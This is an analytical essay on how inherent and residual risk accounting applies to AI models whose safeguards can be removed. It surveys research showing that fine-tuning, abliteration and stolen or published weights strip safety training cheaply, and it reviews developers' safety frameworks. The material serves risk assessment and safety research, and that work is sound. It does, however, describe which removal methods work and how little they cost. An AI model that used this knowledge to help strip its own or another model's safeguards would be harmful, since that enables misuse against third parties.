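# Inherent and residual risk when AI safeguards can be removed

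## What inherent and residual risk mean, and what safeguards AI models have

In enterprise risk management, an organisation identifies what could go wrong across its activities, judges how likely and how serious each problem is, and decides what to do about it. A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Risk managers commonly score each risk twice, first as the level before any controls (inherent risk) and then as the level that remains after them (residual risk). If a warehouse owner installs sprinklers, for example, the residual risk of fire is lower than the inherent risk.

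Developers of large AI models now reason in the same two steps. They estimate what a model could help a malicious user do without safeguards, and then what that user could do with safeguards in place, such as training that makes the model refuse or software that blocks dangerous answers. The second estimate supports a decision to release. But users can persuade a model not to refuse, anyone who holds a copy can retrain it, and a developer that has published a model cannot recall it. Whether a residual-risk figure still means anything then depends partly on facts about AI models and partly on what "inherent risk" and "residual risk" originally meant. Those meanings are less settled than the terms' wide use suggests.

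### The definitions

The best-known definitions come from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private US body funded by five accounting and finance associations. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012) restates them from COSO's 2004 framework. Inherent risk is the risk to an entity if management does nothing to change the risk's likelihood or impact, and residual risk is the risk that remains after management responds.

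Curtis and Carey, Deloitte consultants writing for COSO, warn that the distinction between inherent and residual risk is harder to apply than it looks, because companies read it in two ways. Some take inherent risk to be the level of risk if the present controls fail, and residual risk to be the level if those controls work as designed. Others take inherent risk to be today's level, with the present controls working, and residual risk to be the level they expect after adding the controls they are still considering. Curtis and Carey accept both, depending on the purpose. The choice matters a good deal for AI, because only the first reading, like COSO's original definition, measures the risk when a safeguard is removed. Consider a developer whose model already refuses dangerous requests and who plans to add a filter next month. On the first reading, the inherent risk is the risk from the model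 if its refusals fail. On the second, it is the risk from the model with its refusals working, even though an attacker might remove them.

Neither the risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) nor their companion vocabulary defines inherent risk, and only the vocabulary defines residual risk. In the guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. The guidelines apply to organisations of any kind, and in them ISO asks decision makers to know how much risk remains after treatment, its word for whatever an organisation does about a risk. The vocabulary, ISO 31073, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines residual risk as the risk remaining after risk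 treatment and notes that this can include risk nobody has identified. Some practitioners consider the omission of inherent risk significant because hardly anyone can picture an asset with no controls, as Security Art Work's *De-constructing risk management (I)* argues for computer security.

Engineers who write product standards use a third text, *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which ISO issued jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Residual risk is the risk that remains once risk reduction measures are in place. Guide 51 uses the word "inherent" in the phrase "inherently safe design", which means changing the product itself to eliminate a hazard or reduce a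 risk. This is a kind of control, so it is unrelated to inherent risk in COSO's sense.

### Risk to whom

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 therefore use the word "risk" for different things. COSO's usage is in line with ISO 31000's. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), explains that COSO treats risks as possible events that can affect an organisation's strategy and business objectives. Its sample entries for a company's list of risks include the possibilities that drought will reduce crop yields and revenue and that corrupt dealings will affect the company's operations. Harm to the drought-stricken region or the defrauded public counts in these entries only through its effect on the company.

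The two approaches can overlap. An organisation may make the safety of strangers one of its objectives, and the sample impact scale in Curtis and Carey gives its top score both to significant injuries or deaths among employees or third parties and to a very large financial loss. But the approaches still differ in at least two ways that matter for AI.

ISO 31000 lists sharing a risk, through contracts or insurance, among the ways to treat it. A developer that insures itself against lawsuits lowers the residual risk to its own objectives, but not the risk to people its model might help someone injure. For that reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts as mitigation only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which excludes insurance. It takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content.

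The two standards also differ in who sets the acceptable level of risk. Under ISO 31000, the organisation specifies how much risk it may take. In Guide 51, a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A developer could publish a model, find that its legal and commercial exposure is slight, and correctly record a low residual risk in ISO's sense, while the residual risk in Guide 51's sense is high. Guide 51's sense is more useful here because the worry about removable safeguards is mostly about third parties.

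### The arithmetic

The idea of multiplying a raw risk by the chance that controls miss it is an old one in financial auditing. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter. The textbook formula is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for auditors of US listed companies, defines the three components of audit risk in *AS 1101* (2010). Inherent risk is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to material misstatement, before considering any related controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. The board calls audit risk a "function" of these components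 rather than their product, but TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* describes the first two as a product. Multiplying is sound as long as each factor is conditional on the one before, so that control risk means the chance that a misstatement gets past the company's controls given that one has occurred.

Auditors mostly use the formula to work out how many misstatements their own procedures can miss. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 60% and control risk at 25%. The chance of a misstatement surviving in the accounts is then 15%, so an auditor who will tolerate an audit risk of 3% needs procedures that miss no more than one misstatement in five. The PCAOB allows auditors to rely on a company's controls, and so to set control risk below the maximum of 100%, only with evidence from tests. If the auditor hasn't tested the controls,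 the chance of a surviving misstatement is the full 60%, and the procedures may miss no more than one in twenty. An untested control therefore doesn't lower the assessed risk, however well designed it seems. This convention is stricter than the one most corporate risk scoring follows, and it carries over to AI quite naturally.

The corporate version is simpler:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control effectiveness).

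The term in brackets corresponds to control risk. Security Art Work describes the usual way to estimate it. The analyst rates how mature each control is, converts the rating to a percentage, and reduces the likelihood, the impact or both by that percentage.

For example, a wholesaler keeps £200,000 of frozen fish in a cold store. With no controls, the refrigeration fails and spoils the stock about once in five years, so the inherent risk is £40,000 a year. The owner fits an alarm that brings an engineer in time to save the stock in nine out of ten failures, so control effectiveness is 0.9 and the residual risk is £4,000 a year. If the owner also cuts the stock to £100,000 by ordering smaller deliveries more often, each loss halves and the residual risk falls to £2,000 a year.

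The wholesaler measured risk in money, but many companies score it from one to five, which hides much of how much a safeguard reduces risk. On the sample scale in Curtis and Carey, a likelihood of four covers anything from once in two years to once in 25. The alarm cuts spoilage tenfold, from once in five years to once in fifty, but the score falls by only one or two points.

The rule also assumes that a control's effectiveness is stable, like the alarm's rate of nine in ten. That is reasonable for refrigeration, because the way a compressor fails doesn't depend on the alarm. But people who want a model's help with a weapon look for weaknesses in its safeguards and share what they find, so the safeguards can become less effective over time.

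### What the frameworks take for granted

Enterprise risk management, as its texts describe it, does not assume that controls stay in place, so this is no reason to think it cannot cope with AI. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect. It makes monitoring and review part of treatment, so that measures "become and remain effective", and calls for the remaining risk to be documented, monitored and, where appropriate, treated again. In the vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, even a risk that an organisation has accepted stays subject to monitoring and review. Three of the twenty principles in COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) concern reassessing substantial change, risk alongside performance, and risk management itself.

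The State of Tennessee's guidance, *Inherent and Residual Risk*, pictures controls as a filter with water running through it, with inherent risk above and a smaller pool of residual risk below. It calls for testing controls once they are in place, and for corrective action with a timetable whenever a control is weak, missing or not working properly. More recently, *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a paper COSO commissioned, criticizes "scoring theater", meaning scores that change no decision. It says managers should name in advance the signals that would force them to revisit a choice.

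So the frameworks expect controls to fail, but they assume that somebody will be able to notice and respond. ISO asks organisations to name risk owners, people with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk, and that authority is of little use when someone else holds the object. When the battery in the fish wholesaler's alarm dies, the residual risk returns to its inherent level, but only until the next monthly test, because the wholesaler still has the key to the cold store. A useful word for this is custody, which for an AI model means that the developer still possesses the model and the service that runs it, and so can observe the safeguards, repair them and, if necessary, withdraw the model.

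When no treatment is available, ISO says the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review. A developer that has published a model can do this and watch what people do with the copies, but it cannot repair a safeguard on them.

Product safety engineers have never had custody in this sense, which is perhaps why Guide 51 reads differently. A manufacturer sells a saw, and the buyer can unscrew the guard. ISO/IEC asks designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the supplier did not intend but could readily predict from human behaviour. The examples concern children, the elderly and people with disabilities, so the drafters probably had mistakes in mind more than malice, but deliberately stripping a model's safeguards fits the wording well enough. ISO/IEC also ranks protective measures. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices,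 then information for users, because built-in measures tend to last, whereas even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated" and users may ignore instructions. It matters a great deal whether an AI safeguard is more like the saw's design or its guard.

### The safeguards and how they are lost

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer combines with the user's text to produce a reply. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, adjusts them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download. Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's service and get answers back without ever receiving the weights.

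Ziosi and colleagues sort measures against AI risk by whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system, or the wider ecosystem. A developer's own safeguards mostly act on the first three.

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the data before training. If they remove documents about making a virus more transmissible, for example, the model learns less about that subject. This is the closest thing AI has to inherently safe design because it targets the model's ability itself.

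Safety training comes later and aims at behaviour. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them, which shifts the weights so that it tends to refuse such requests. The model may well still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Safety training therefore functions more like a guard than like part of the design, although it looks like design because it is stored in the same file as everything else.

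Other safeguards are part of the service rather than the model. An input filter is a separate program that checks a request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations and lets the developer suspend a customer. Weight security covers the access controls, encryption and limits on staff and network traffic that keep the weights file from leaving the developer's systems. It doesn't affect the model's answers, but the filters and monitoring depend on the developer keeping control of the weights.

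An attacker can get around these safeguards in several ways, some of which remove more of them than others. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. It does not change the weights, and the developer still runs the filters, can still identify the account, and can train the model against the jailbreak once it is discovered. Fine-tuning removes more, because it changes the weights that produce the refusals. But when customers fine-tune a model hosted by the developer, the altered copy stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can inspect the training examples and filter the copy's outputs.

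When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses custody of every copy that people download. A company that hosts the model may add filters for its customers, but people with bad intentions don't have to use that company. The developer also loses custody of a copy that is stolen, though fewer people hold it, and the developer did not choose them and may not know they exist. The developer's own service keeps running with every filter in place, so the residual-risk figure calculated for that service will look as sound as it did before the theft.

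| Safeguard | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stays, though a user can paste in missing facts | Weakens if the new examples teach the missing material | Stays until a holder trains the material back in | As for published weights |
| Safety training | Fails for that conversation | May disappear from the customer's version | Stays until a holder fine-tunes it away | As for published weights |
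| Input and output filters | Stay, unless the input fools them too | Stay | Gone | Gone from the stolen copy |
| Account monitoring | Stays | Stays | Gone | Gone from the stolen copy |
| Weight security | Stays | Stays | Given up | Has already failed |

Once other people have the weights, by either route, the only safeguards left are data filtering and safety training. Both take effect through the weights, which those people can edit, so any credit for them in a residual-risk score has to depend on how much effort it takes to undo them.

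## How easily safety training is removed from a model

Undoing safety training takes very little effort. Since 2023, several research groups have removed most of a model's refusals with between ten and a few hundred training examples, usually for under $250. People who disagree about publishing weights tend to agree that safety training is easy to remove. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) favours open release, while *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) warns that a developer cannot take a release back, but the two papers report almost the same experimental results.

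### Why a small update is enough

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Safety training uses far less data and leaves most of that knowledge in place, so someone can reverse the training just by changing how the model tends to begin its replies, without teaching it anything dangerous.

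A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and safety training seems to work largely by changing the first few. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 330 harmful instructions on small open-weight models from Meta (Llama 2) and Google (Gemma), with and without safety training. The safety-trained versions opened with a stock refusal about 96% of the time. The versions without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions for Llama 2 and 85% for Gemma. When the researchers started the response with a stock refusal, those same versions gave harmful answers only 1% to 16% of the time, depending on the refusal's wording. Presumably they had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to help.

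The team then compared the two versions' predictions at each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed a great deal at the first few tokens and not much after that. Qi and colleagues think this is because training rarely pushes the model to change its later predictions. People who write example replies don't write ones that give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow one. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions again changed most at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four small updates to the weights, and to 87.9% after six.

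In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe safety training as a routing problem: the model recognises a harmful request, and safety training connects that recognition to a refusal. They fine-tuned a newer Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, until it stopped refusing, then measured its internal signals at each layer. The signal for refusal still grew towards the output, but a signal for compliance grew faster, and the model complied. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the altered one, at the first token of the reply, restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. A model that could no longer recognise harmful requests would probably have needed more examples.

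*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on another explanation for why safety training is weak, which is that models are elastic. On this account, each body of training data pulls on the model in proportion to its size, so further training of almost any kind lets the model drift back towards its pre-training. This explanation may well be compatible with the others, but it is less clear how widely any of them apply. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings, and that finding a localised refusal mechanism does not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter. For risk accounting, how quickly safety training can be removed matters more than why it can be removed, and the evidence on speed is stronger.

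### The first experiments

Four teams published experiments in removing safety training from models in October and November 2023. Two teams, Yang and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues, worked on models whose weights they had downloaded. The other two fine-tuned models hosted by OpenAI, using the company's own service. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model.

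| Experiment | Model | Training examples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat (open weights) | 100 | Up to one hour on one processor | Harmful answers rose from 0% to 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B (open weights) | Unpublished synthetic set | Under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to about 1% |
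| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (hosted) | 340 | Under $245 | Harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Qi and colleagues tested 330 instructions and counted only answers that an automatic judge gave its highest harmfulness score. Zhan and colleagues had a person label answers to 59 requests. Lermen and colleagues mostly searched for stock refusal phrases, with a human reader as a check. Still, all the changes are so large that the choice of measure hardly matters.

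A risk manager who used the refusal rate of Llama 2-Chat 70B as its control effectiveness would enter 0.95 and calculate a residual risk one-twentieth of the inherent risk. Against an attacker who has the weights and $200, the correct value is about 0.01, which leaves the residual risk almost as high as the inherent risk.

Yang and colleagues used about 100 examples to undo Llama 2's safety training, for which they note Meta had used about 100,000. They repeated the attack on eight models from five organisations. The models broke their safety rules on between 0% and 25.5% of test questions before the attack, and on between 98% and 99.5% afterwards, so the weakness did not come from one company's methods.

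The loss of safety training was also general. The test questions in *Shadow Alignment* came from three categories of harm that the training examples did not cover, and although all the examples were in English, the altered Llama model answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which only taught the model to be obedient. Training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged the examples. A model appears to have something closer to a single disposition to refuse than a separate rule for each dangerous subject, so an attacker can remove all of it at once.

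Published cost figures for these attacks are upper limits on what an attacker has to spend. Of the roughly $245 estimated by Zhan and colleagues, fine-tuning accounted for about $63. Most of the rest was wages for people to write harmful requests, which other models could also do. A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported stripping the safety training from the open-weight Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and in half an hour on a free cloud service for the 8-billion-parameter version. Neither $2.50 nor the $200 reported by Lermen and colleagues would deter an attacker, although the two figures are not fully comparable because the $200 included the cost of producing the training data.

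### Losing safeguards by accident

Companies routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes, and they can remove a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose makers assume that the original safety training still works. The researchers tested that assumption by fine-tuning models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. With Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly did slightly less damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites a similar loss of safety after training on mathematics problems.

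These losses are much smaller than those from a deliberate attack, but the accidental losses reported in 2026 are larger. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 6% to 75%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7% to 64%. Part of the difference from 2023 is probably that Guo and colleagues trained more aggressively than Qi and colleagues, who kept to Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2 and found that harsher ones did more damage.

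Additional safety training before fine-tuning did not help much. Guo and colleagues trained two copies of the Llama model on extra safety examples until neither gave a harmful answer to any test request. They then fine-tuned both on the same 100 harmless examples. The copy trained on 256 extra safety examples then gave harmful answers to 86% of the requests, which is worse than the model with no extra safety training, and the copy trained on about 10,000 did so for 60%. A model's refusal rate at release is therefore a poor measure of how durable its refusals are, and a residual-risk figure based on that rate alone is unreliable for the same reason.

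Careful customers can reduce the damage. Earlier researchers suspected that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset did most of the harm, so Guo and colleagues tried selecting the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training. By one method of selection, harmful answers came to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for examples picked at random. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, worked far better. With 100 examples it left the Llama model at 2% harmful answers, although with 5,000 the figure climbed to 45%. (The Qwen model reached only 9%.)

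Repair also takes little work. Ten written refusals were enough to restore the model after training on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after 5,000. A company that tests its customised model and finds the refusals gone can therefore put them back in an afternoon, though an attacker would have no reason to. Ordinary risk management handles this kind of control failure well, as long as somebody runs the test. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that nothing ensures anyone does so for copies of an open-weight model. The developer evaluated the original, and people use the derivatives without a fresh evaluation.

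### Whether newer models are harder to strip

The 2023 experiments used models now very old, and developers have had three years to respond. If safety training had become much harder to remove since then, the early results would no longer apply to current models.

In early 2025, fine-tuning could still undo the safety training of some of the strongest models available for it. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, refused almost all harmful requests before fine-tuning and had a harmfulness score above 80% afterwards. Fine-tuning on at most 5,000 examples per model had a similar effect on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune, even though two of the three companies screened the training data. The companies could still have filtered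 the altered models' answers on their own services.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on open-weight models. Earlier studies each used their own attacks and measures, so nobody could compare how well different models resisted tampering. *TamperBench* applies the same nine attacks to 21 models, 16 of them ordinary releases and five with added defences against tampering. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, to represent cases where safeguards are weakened by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in different ways, some by training it to respond to a jailbreak. The last alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

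For each pairing of a model and an attack, the team ran 40 trials with different settings. They excluded trials in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and kept the most harmful result from the rest. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which grades each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A refusal scores 0. The test is deliberately demanding because it estimates what a patient attacker, rather than a casual one, could achieve.

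All 21 models failed the test. The worst attack on each model produced an average score above 0.74, and the range was 0.86 to 0.90 for the ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters. The added defences made little difference overall. Training the model on a jailbreak was usually the most effective method, but it was only slightly more effective than plain harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker doesn't need to know which method is best. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it led to an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

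Hossain and colleagues found no sign that safety training is harder to remove from larger models. They attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with only 64 harmful examples and got a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. However, they did few runs on larger models, and the published comparisons do not include the largest open-weight models. Those models seem unlikely to be much more resistant, but this is a guess.

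One recent piece of evidence about abliteration points partly the other way. Abliteration edits a model's weights directly to suppress refusal, without any training on harmful examples. It needs a few hundred prompts and one processor, and it relies on the finding that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single pattern of internal activity. The developer of a newer variant had reported that the standard technique was increasingly failing on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested that claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, using 972 harmful requests and the same search budget throughout.

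How easily safety training could be removed depended on the model and the method. In the OLMo family, one standard method left the older release refusing 4% of requests and the newer one 65%, but a newer variant of the method left them refusing 13% and 11%, respectively. In the Gemma family, that variant worked much better on the newer release than on the older one, while in the Qwen family it worked worse. Young ran most combinations only once, and the results of such searches vary a good deal from run to run, so the individual figures are unreliable. Taken together, they suggest that some newer models resist some tools. An attacker can try another tool, however, so a safeguard's durability depends on how well it withstands the best one available.

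### Stripped copies in public repositories

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already modified. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, holds thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open-weight models. They report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model whose release OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for further safety tests.

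These counts come from an opinion article that does not explain how they were obtained, so they should be used cautiously. They measure uploads rather than users, and some uploads are just compressed or merged versions of models already uploaded. Still, there is little doubt that stripped copies are plentiful and easy to find.

Publicly shared copies of models with their safety training removed seem to work well. Young tested eight, and four of them refused less than the study's own best version of the same model. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, while the original refused 90%. The average score of these four copies on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding was within one percentage point of the original's. People can also share just an add-on file instead of a full copy. *Badllama 3* describes one of under 100 megabytes that immediately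 removes the refusals from anyone's copy of Llama 3.

Only one person has to pay the $200 or $2.50 to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can download the stripped copy. A risk assessment should therefore estimate how soon after release the first good stripped copy will appear, rather than how many attackers have the skill to fine-tune a model.

### Compliance and competence

A model that agrees to help with something harmful may still be bad at it. Most of these experiments measured whether the model refused, and some measured little else. Zhan and colleagues also required answers to contain useful information, and StrongREJECT gives credit for answers that are specific and convincing. But a convincing answer can be wrong, and an automatic judge cannot determine whether instructions would work just by reading them.

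Light training to remove safeguards generally doesn't damage a model's abilities, but heavier training can. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Lermen and colleagues measured 62% before the attack and 63% after it, and Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4 slipped only from 82.0% to 81.3%. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the highest harmfulness score without limiting lost ability, one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples left Llama-3.1-8B at 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. That model answered 71% of harmful requests, but its answers were probably of little use.

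Alternatively, the model may never have had the ability. Young cites work in which removing refusals raised a model's unsafe compliance on security tasks from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score for doing the tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study Young cites, coding models with their refusals removed agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that the models of the time offered limited scope for misuse. They were concerned about later models, which would have much more knowledge but the same weak safeguards.

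The removal experiments show that an attacker who can retrain a model can remove its safety training with little effort, but they do not measure how much harm follows. Removing refusals gives the attacker roughly the ability that the original model already had. Measuring that ability requires a different test, in which experts check whether the stripped model's help is correct and better than what people could find without it.

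## The view that the split works when safeguards are tested and kept under control

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can accept every result of the removal experiments and still defend a low residual-risk figure. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how Google decides whether its most capable models are safe enough to release, explains that the weights need protecting because anyone who obtains or alters them may be able to remove Google's safeguards.

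On this view, residual risk is an estimate for one model, offered to certain users through a certain service, as of a certain date. The developer makes this estimate by having people attack the safeguards, and revises it when someone finds a better attack. The estimate is meaningful even though the safeguards may not last, just as the fish wholesaler's £4,000 a year is meaningful even though it holds only while the alarm works.

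Practitioners in older fields also give some credit to controls that people can defeat. Auditors give it to controls they have tested, and Guide 51 gives it to guards that users may bypass. Whether AI developers should be allowed to do the same depends on what they test and what prompts them to reassess.

### Google's five steps

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, covers a few kinds of severe harm, including chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, Google DeepMind defines at least one "Critical Capability Level", the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. For example, a model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. The new version adds lower, "Tracked" levels in some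 areas for harm that would be significant but not severe.

After identifying the risks, Google assesses inherent risk, in practice by testing whether the model has reached one of the critical levels. The testers give the model tools and extra computing time to bring out what it can do. They also set an alert threshold for each level, meant to warn the company before a model reaches it. The result is closer to a yes or no than to an auditor's percentage. If the model has not reached a critical level, Google accepts the risk, because the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm.

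A model that has reached a level needs mitigations, Google's word for controls. Security mitigations keep people from stealing or altering the weights. Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with the model through the service. They include safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, identity checks, patches for known jailbreaks, and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses).

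The fourth step is the residual risk assessment. Google tests the safeguards with automated evaluations and with red teams, people who act as malicious users. The assessors can then weigh other factors, such as how likely misuse is, how widely Google will offer the model, and whether the model might become more capable after the assessment. They can also consider the likelihood and consequences of the safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If the model has reached a critical level, Google adds a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

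Google's assessors look at the refusal rate together with resistance to jailbreaks, and can consider outright defeat of the safeguards separately. This deals with the simplest form of the worry about removable safeguards, which is that a developer will enter the refusal rate as its control effectiveness. In the formula from enterprise risk management, the chance of defeat lowers control effectiveness, so the formula doesn't have to change.

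This offers only limited reassurance, because under the framework the assessment "could" take these factors into account but does not have to. Google gives no formula or weights for combining them, and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Two assessors could both follow the framework and still disagree considerably about how much a filter reduces risk.

In the last step, an internal governance body must find the residual risk acceptable before Google releases a model outside the company. For a model that could help with misuse, this requires one finding about the deployment mitigations and another about the security of the weights. After release, Google may revise the assessment, the safety case or the safeguards in response to monitoring and incidents.

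### Security as the safeguard for the other safeguards

The filters and monitoring on Google's service do not apply to a stolen copy of a model, so Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each critical capability. The levels come from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, that ranks protections by the kind of attacker they should withstand.

For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's second level plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, which are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. On weapons, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help have few resources, so they are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. Well-resourced states might well want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but Google expects automated defences and social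 adaptation to reduce the effects of a theft, and judges that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

So Google has decided which thieves are worth stopping, and does not claim that nobody could steal the weights. That is reasonable, but Google checks security against a recommended level and assesses the deployment separately, so the chance of theft may never enter the residual-risk estimate for the service. Theft could easily be the larger part of the risk. If the safeguards on a service stop all but 1% of the potential harm, and there is a 3% chance that thieves will take the weights and pass them around, theft accounts for roughly three times as much risk as the service does.

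For models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the developer argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover both people who use the developer's products and people who steal the weights, so a developer with excellent filters but poor security could not make it.

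### How OpenAI changed what it measures

OpenAI first used a more literal version of the two-step accounting and later dropped part of it. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced a scorecard with one column for risk before mitigation and one for risk after. Testers would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own.

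Testers would score each model before and after mitigation, using the same tests on different versions of it. The versions tested for the first score included some that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the misuse in question and left without safeguards, to show what it called the "worst known case". For the second score, testers would use the model with its safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. In one invented example, a model that wrote as persuasively as a newspaper's opinion page scored medium before mitigation, but low afterwards because its safeguards reduced its writing to the level of a poor article.

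In the second column, a model that refuses a test question gets the same score as a model that cannot answer it, even though the removal experiments showed that a little fine-tuning can bring the refused answers back. OpenAI did want its testers to look for the worst known case in this column too, so the scheme was less naive than this suggests. Still, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". OpenAI did not explain the flaw, but it probably meant that such tests can mistake refusal for inability.

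The 2025 version replaced the scorecard with two reports. The Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, is the nearest thing to an inherent-risk assessment. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, and they match their methods to the access attackers will have, which can mean fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a way to draw out more capability. Google's framework defines its critical levels as what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", but does not specify whether testers remove the refusals first.

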